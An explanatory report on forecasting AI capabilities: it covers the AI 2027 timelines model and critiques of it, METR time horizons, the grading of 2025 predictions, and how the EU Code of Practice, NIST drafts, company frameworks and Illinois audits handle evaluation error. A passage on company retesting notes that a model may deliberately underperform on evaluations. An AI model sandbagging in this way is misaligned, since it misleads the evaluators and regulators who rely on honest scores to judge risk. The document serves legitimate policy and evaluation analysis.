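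| Reduction in each successive doubling time | Months from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| 5% | 57 |
| 10% | 41 |
| 15% | 31 |

The original model used a fixed 10% whenever growth accelerated. The forecast depended heavily on this number, for which there was little evidence. A reader might still have thought the forecast was robust because the date hardly changed with the starting horizon or the target.

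Whether the model's insensitivity to the starting point is a defect depends on what stays fixed. In the example, the first doubling takes 5 months from either start. Lifland expects acceleration because he thinks long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, and an AI system that has these skills for a one-month task needs little more for a two-month task. On this view, the doubling time depends on the horizon already reached. If a doubling from a 4-hour horizon takes 5 months, the four doublings before it took longer, between 5.6 and 7.6 months each.

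| Assumption | From 4 hours | From 15 minutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 5 months | 61.4 months | 81.4 months | 20.0 months |
| The first doubling takes 5 months from either start, later ones 10% less | 36.3 months | 41.0 months | 4.7 months |
| The doubling time depends on the horizon, and is 5 months at 4 hours | 36.3 months | 62.5 months | 26.2 months |

Lifland and his colleagues replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, as in the last row. With both changes, the date moves more than it does under constant growth. So titotal found a real fault in how the program behaves when someone changes one number, but this doesn't refute accelerating growth.

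The middle row can still be right. Suppose METR had overstated every horizon 16-fold but had measured the current doubling time correctly. The first doubling would take 5 months whatever the true horizon was, and if acceleration had already begun, the correction would barely change the date. If acceleration began only at a true horizon of 4 hours, the four extra doublings would take 5 months each, or 20 months in total. Lifland thinks acceleration is more likely at longer horizons, and in May 2025 he changed the model to reflect this.

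The most direct evidence on whether doublings get easier would be a series of doubling times at horizons of days and weeks, but METR's task suite can't measure these reliably. The same-time comparison by Whitfill and colleagues is another test. If doublings get easier, their lines of horizon against computing power should bend upwards, but the lines level off somewhat. That counts against acceleration at the short horizons of the systems they compared, but Lifland expects acceleration to become substantial only at horizons of weeks or months. Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, which suggests that a burst of fast doublings can come from the measurement scale and then end.

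Researchers could also compare how fast horizons are growing for different kinds of work at the same date. Horizons for visual computer use are much shorter than those for software, so they should be growing more slowly if the doubling time depends on the horizon reached, but at a similar rate if it depends on the industry's computing power and research effort. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* claims that horizons for software tasks with easily checked results are already well into accelerating growth, because an AI system can keep noticing and repairing its mistakes. Even if that is true, the acceleration may not extend to work in which mistakes are hard to notice.

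### The case for publishing the model anyway

titotal concluded that people should not make important decisions on the basis of a model with neither a strong theory nor a good match to data. Lifland and his colleagues replied that nobody has a validated model of when AI will automate research, and that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a large cost now for benefits over several decades. Ignoring AI because its future is too speculative amounts to assuming that it will change little in that time. Avoiding every long commitment amounts to assuming the opposite. In their view, an explicit guess is better than either, because other people can examine it and correct it, as titotal did.

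They gave a similar answer to the criticism that the model was too complicated for so little data. Leaving out the effect of AI on research sets that effect to zero, which isn't a neutral assumption. A forecaster who thinks zero is wrong will then adjust the final date by feel, and readers can't see how. Putting a rough estimate into the model shows readers the assumption and lets them replace it. Wide uncertainty should include the chance that superhuman coders arrive early, and being unprepared for that could be very harmful.

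In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi agreed that the gaps were worth examining but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Lifland and his colleagues also gave little weight to METR's oldest measurements, which come from a different set of very short tasks.

Their argument justifies making and publishing the forecast, but it is a weaker defence of the particular curve, because a simple alternative existed. METR's long-run exponential trend, which titotal also extended, reached Jurkovic's required horizon in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. Nobody had validated that extrapolation for such long tasks either, but it needs fewer assumptions, so it is a useful baseline for judging how much the additional ones contribute.

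Rough estimates also leave room for unintended tuning, which Knutti suspected in climate models. Lifland said he had tried not to choose inputs that supported what he already believed, but probably had done so to some extent. The model was also the main reason that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his own median later, to 2028.

### What the corrections changed

Before titotal's critique appeared, Lifland had started revising the model, mainly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic list how much each change moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version.

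| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Allow for diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Make acceleration more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Add uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | 3 months later |
| Add uncertainty about the 10% reduction | 1 month later |
| Raise software's starting share of progress from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |

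Together with smaller changes, these moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. Correcting the error in the research speed-up moved it another nine months, to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

The two largest changes both concern how much AI systems speed up research before they can do it alone. In the more complicated version of the model, titotal found that removing this speed-up delayed Lifland's median by four years. The speed-up and the rate of acceleration affect the forecast date most, and the speed-up is the input for which forecasters had the least data.

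In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both versions. Its estimates for the full automation of coding were three to five years later than the old model's, in significant part because its builders expected research to speed up less before that point. The new model still assumes that growth accelerates, but it ties each doubling to effective compute, the computing power that would give the same performance with the training methods of a fixed year. It also drops the RE-Bench step.

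Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, within three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The first reason the update lists is the switch to METR's newer task suite. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and added evidence from AI companies' revenue and from uplift, which is how much AI speeds up research. The added evidence should make the forecast less dependent on a task suite that has become too easy for the best systems.

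### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 also made predictions for 2025, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared them with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later thought the figure was about 75%.

A pace score expresses a forecast's error in time rather than in value. If a measure needs twelve months to make the progress that the scenario allotted to eight, its pace is 67%. The graders scored the individual measures this way and combined the scores. This avoids having to choose a tolerance in points, but the result depends on the scale. Suppose the scenario predicted that a horizon would rise from 15 minutes to 4 hours, but it rose only to 1 hour. The pace would be 50% if progress is measured in doublings and 20% if it is measured in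 minutes.

The measured speed of progress also depends on the start date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system behind the model's 15-minute starting horizon, came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 reached 26 minutes in August. Counting from February gives one doubling every 6.8 months, or 66% of the speed implied by the model's 4.5-month doubling time. Counting from the forecast's publication in April gives one every 5.3 months, or 85% of that speed.

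If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. At 75%, it would arrive in late 2027. The forecasters had already said the scenario was faster than their medians, so a pace below 100% is roughly what they expected, and the 65% doesn't show that they were too optimistic about speed. An average pace of about 60% would reach the milestone in mid-2028, in line with Jurkovic's median, and about 37% would reach it in mid-2030, in line with Lifland's.

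Errors in opposite directions can also offset each other in the overall score. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that company revenue was ahead of the scenario, and that the 80% score for AI companies' finances averaged revenue with valuation. Predicting revenue well is weak evidence that the forecasters understood how fast AI systems were learning to do research.

One year of results can barely test the mechanism behind the dates, so a pace of 65% doesn't refute it, and even a pace of 100% would not have confirmed it. With a first doubling of 5 months, accelerating growth gives 2.6 doublings in a year and constant growth gives 2.4. The resulting horizons differ by about 15%, far less than METR's margin of error. After two years they differ by a factor of 2.7, and after three by a factor of about 30. The research speed-up was also too small to matter in 2025. A factor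 of 1.1 on algorithms makes overall progress only 5% faster, so a model without the speed-up would have made nearly the same predictions.

Rerunning the 2025 model with the actual computing power and uplift would separate errors in the inputs from errors in the model's response to them, as climate researchers do with forcing. This requires a good measurement of uplift, and the scenario's prediction of uplift was one of its worst. In comments on the grading, AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because the scenario came out before METR published its trial in which AI tools slowed developers down. It added that uplift in late 2025 was about the level it had estimated for the start of the year.

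Suppose the scenario predicted that uplift would rise from 10% to 20% over the year, but it actually rose from zero to 10%. Measuring from the scenario's starting point would show no progress, even though uplift rose by the predicted amount. The graders compared their new estimate with the old, unrevised one, so the low score came mostly from an error in the level of uplift and is poor evidence about its rate of change, which the model needs.

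## What AI rules and company policies require of forecasts and evaluations

The AI Futures Project published its forecast voluntarily and graded it by a method it chose. AI companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also commit to making forecasts, which they must show to a regulator. The Code does not specify how much error is acceptable in these forecasts or how they must respond when their inputs change, but its rules on safety margins and test conditions come close to setting both criteria.

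### Forecasting the next risk tier

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

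A company that signs defines risk tiers, or levels of dangerous capability. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and estimates made with other companies. It must justify the estimate and include its assumptions and uncertainties.

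A company that forecasts 2029 but reaches the tier in 2027 hasn't broken this commitment just by being wrong. It also doesn't have to show how the date would change if an assumption failed. A company could report "three years, assuming fourfold growth in computing power" from either Model A or Model B, although the two make different predictions about what would happen if growth slowed.

The Code does create the records needed for a later check. Companies give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted safety framework, which contains the estimates, within five business days of approving it. They reassess the framework at least every 12 months and log any changes. After several years, the office could compare the estimated dates with the actual ones. But a company may cross only two or three tiers in that time, whereas a bank's breach count covers 250 trading days. The office may also lack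 the staff to make the comparison. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and they recommended a foresight unit.

### Margins for past errors

Under the Code, a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and must include a safety margin. The margin must account for possible improvements after the assessment, inadequate elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is the closest the Code comes to the tolerance criterion.

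Suppose a risk tier begins at a time horizon of 40 hours, and the company's past estimates proved too low by up to a factor of two once users found better ways to run its models. With a margin of two, the company would treat a measured horizon of 20 hours as reaching the tier. A British transport modeller whose errors are too large may have to improve the model or justify using it, whereas an AI company under the Code can keep an inaccurate evaluation if it allows for the inaccuracy. This is sensible when no better evaluation exists, but the Code doesn't specify how to turn past errors into a margin, so another company with the same record could choose a margin of 1.2.

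The margin also works only if somebody has measured the past errors, which is hard for time horizons because nobody observes the true value.

### Valid evaluations and realistic conditions

The Code requires the evaluations for a full risk assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test. A company can show it by, for example, using large samples, keeping test answers out of the training data, or rerunning the evaluation with one part changed, such as the strength of the prompts. Such a rerun is a response test, but the Code doesn't require it or specify how much the result should change.

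External validity means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company may show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and how varied it is. Such documentation helps a reader find weaknesses, but it can't show that real danger changes when the score does. For example, documenting every difference between counting extra heartbeats and counting deaths would not have shown the cardiologists who ran CAST that the drugs were killing patients.

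The rules on elicitation are more specific. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods, adjusting tools, prompts and computing budgets to reduce the risk of underestimating what the model can do. They must also at least match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could manage, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use. AISI found that success on hacking tasks rises with the token budget, so a company can't rely on a score from 2 million tokens if the relevant attackers could use 50 million. The rules therefore determine which score to use, but not what score is acceptable.

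Companies also report their results to the AI Office, along with the scoring method, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must explain uncertainties about how people will use the model and state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for its safety would fail. The reporting rules don't explicitly mention error ranges for scores, although measuring statistical significance is one suggested way to show internal validity.

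### A "negligible" difference

The Code has something like a tolerance in one place. A company can skip some requirements, including independent outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on every relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error", which the Code doesn't quantify.

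A new model's chance of passing depends on what difference counts as "negligible". Suppose each benchmark has 200 questions, the older model's true success rate is 50%, and the new model's is 55%. The difference between their scores on a benchmark then has a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone. If "negligible" means zero, the new model has about a 16% chance of passing on one benchmark and less than 1% on all three, assuming independent errors. If it means 5 points, the chances are 50% and about 13%. The Code also calls for a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error, which should lead a careful company to favour the stricter reading.

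This tolerance compares one AI model with another, so it can't reveal a fault that affects both scores equally, such as a harness that lowers both.

### What an average score estimates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published voluntary advice on evaluations. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft, AI 800-2, open for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out the gap between benchmark scores and performance in practice.

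A second document, AI 800-3, deals directly with evaluation models. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well an AI system does on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two.

If a system always answers the same 60 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 40, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, and running the test again would not change it. But another 100 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error of the generalized accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points, so the 95% range is roughly 50% to 70%. A forecast of 66% would be wrong about the benchmark accuracy but consistent with the evidence about the generalized accuracy.

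NIST estimated generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which in their simplest form are

log(p / (1 − p)) = capability of the system − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index works in a similar way, but with whole benchmarks in place of questions. NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It often gave narrower error ranges than simple averages, at the price of more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

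The method also revealed differences that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, reading tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their success varied more between questions. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the difficulty ratings assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the AI models. Fithian raised a similar doubt about METR's use of human working time.

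NIST wants evaluators to disclose their assumptions and state which kind of accuracy they are estimating. It lets them choose the method because it considers no single formula right for every evaluation. Readers can apply a tolerance sensibly if they have the error range, but that range doesn't cover tasks that differ from the benchmark's questions.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, also leaves this question open. Its published practices for automated evaluations don't cover interpreting results, which includes judging whether a score is accurate enough for a decision.

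### When companies test again

Full assessments are slow and expensive, so developers need a rule for when a new model requires one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the industry body's members. Many developers decide in advance how large a rise in performance, or how much elapsed time, will trigger a fuller assessment, even if the model still seems far from a dangerous level. They may also treat a result as valid only for a limited time, because users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release.

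Earlier company policies set numerical thresholds for these triggers using effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as hardware. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. All three companies have since revised their policies, so these thresholds may no longer apply.

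A trigger of this kind depends on an assumption about how capability responds. A fourfold increase is a safe interval only if capability can't rise from harmless to dangerous within it. The table shows how much a time horizon would grow before each trigger, at the elasticity of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues found and at twice that value.

| Increase in effective compute | Growth in time horizon, elasticity 0.45 | Growth in time horizon, elasticity 0.9 |
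|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2024) | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |

If a company tests at every fourfold increase, a safety margin of two is just enough with the first elasticity and much too small with the second. Checking the elasticity would therefore directly apply the response criterion. A time limit gives some protection when the estimate is wrong, because the company has to test again whether or not its measure of computing power reflects the change.

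The Code lets each company decide what triggers lighter tests, but the company must describe and justify those triggers. A company must also update its report to the AI Office if its case for the model's safety has materially weakened, for example because the model has new tools or a larger computing budget. For its most capable models, the company must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

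Developers use forecasts cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum advises treating projections of future capability as "indicative only", and adds that nobody can yet reliably predict how a benchmark improvement will translate into real-world capability. A jump that departs from the historical pattern is still a reason to investigate, and so is an unexpectedly low score, since the model may be deliberately underperforming.

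Some of the Forum's members run something close to a proper response test. In a threat simulation, some novices attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous task with help from an AI model, while others use only ordinary resources. The difference in success between the two groups measures the effect of access to the model. Developers can then use the results to determine which score on a cheaper test corresponds to real assistance, much as statisticians test a surrogate endpoint against the outcome that matters. These trials cost too much to repeat for every model, and the organisers remove some obstacles that real attackers would face, such as obtaining materials.

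### The Illinois audits

In 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The law, SB 315, regulates models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley (2026). The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

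DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage severe risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a broader audit that covers compliance with the law's obligations and assesses internal controls. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audit determines whether the developer has "substantially complied". Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor must have technical expertise and that the developer must provide the necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

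This kind of audit tests whether a developer did what it was supposed to do. If the developer's framework requires a new evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, an auditor can check the dates and the calculations, but there is much less to check if the framework requires only "appropriate" evaluations. Neither audit would necessarily show whether the evaluation was accurate. Similarly, a bank supervisor could confirm that a bank had counted its breaches correctly even if the bank's model reacted too slowly to a crisis.

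### Fixed numbers or the developer's choice

There are good reasons not to write a number into these rules yet. NIST describes AI measurement as an emerging field in which claims about a capability often don't match what the benchmark measures. A rule written in 2024 around SWE-bench Verified would have relied on a test that OpenAI abandoned in 2026. A rule based on METR's horizons would have been constrained by the 16-hour limit of its task suite. American bank regulators excluded generative AI from their 2026 guidance partly because it is changing so fast. A poorly chosen number can also do harm, because companies may focus on meeting it and stop looking for risks it doesn't cover.

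A developer that chooses its own risk tiers, tests, margins and triggers may choose a combination that its model passes, even if every method it uses is defensible. For example, if a developer set the threshold for a tier at a time horizon of 10 hours, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 would fall on both sides of it, depending on the curve and the adjustment for errors in task length. A developer that picked the analysis after seeing the results could justify placing the model above or below the threshold.

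Trying several analyses makes a favourable result more likely, even if nobody intends to cheat. If each of five independent analyses has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Analyses of the same data are never fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but usually still well above 20%.

The Code limits this freedom. Companies must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, which makes it harder to show only the favourable ones. Their methods must be at least state of the art, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. But these rules can't produce results from tests a company chose not to run. The Code also defines "best practice" partly by what companies in the industry accept, so a weak method may come to look like the standard if they all adopt it.

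Some developers register their methods, including the scoring rules and statistical analysis, before an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum recognises that this guards against adjusting the criteria afterwards, but warns that it may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. That is a reason to allow changes, but a developer could still register its original plan, correct any flaw it finds, and report the results with and without the correction. Under the M15 guideline, drug companies should likewise set their criteria in advance.
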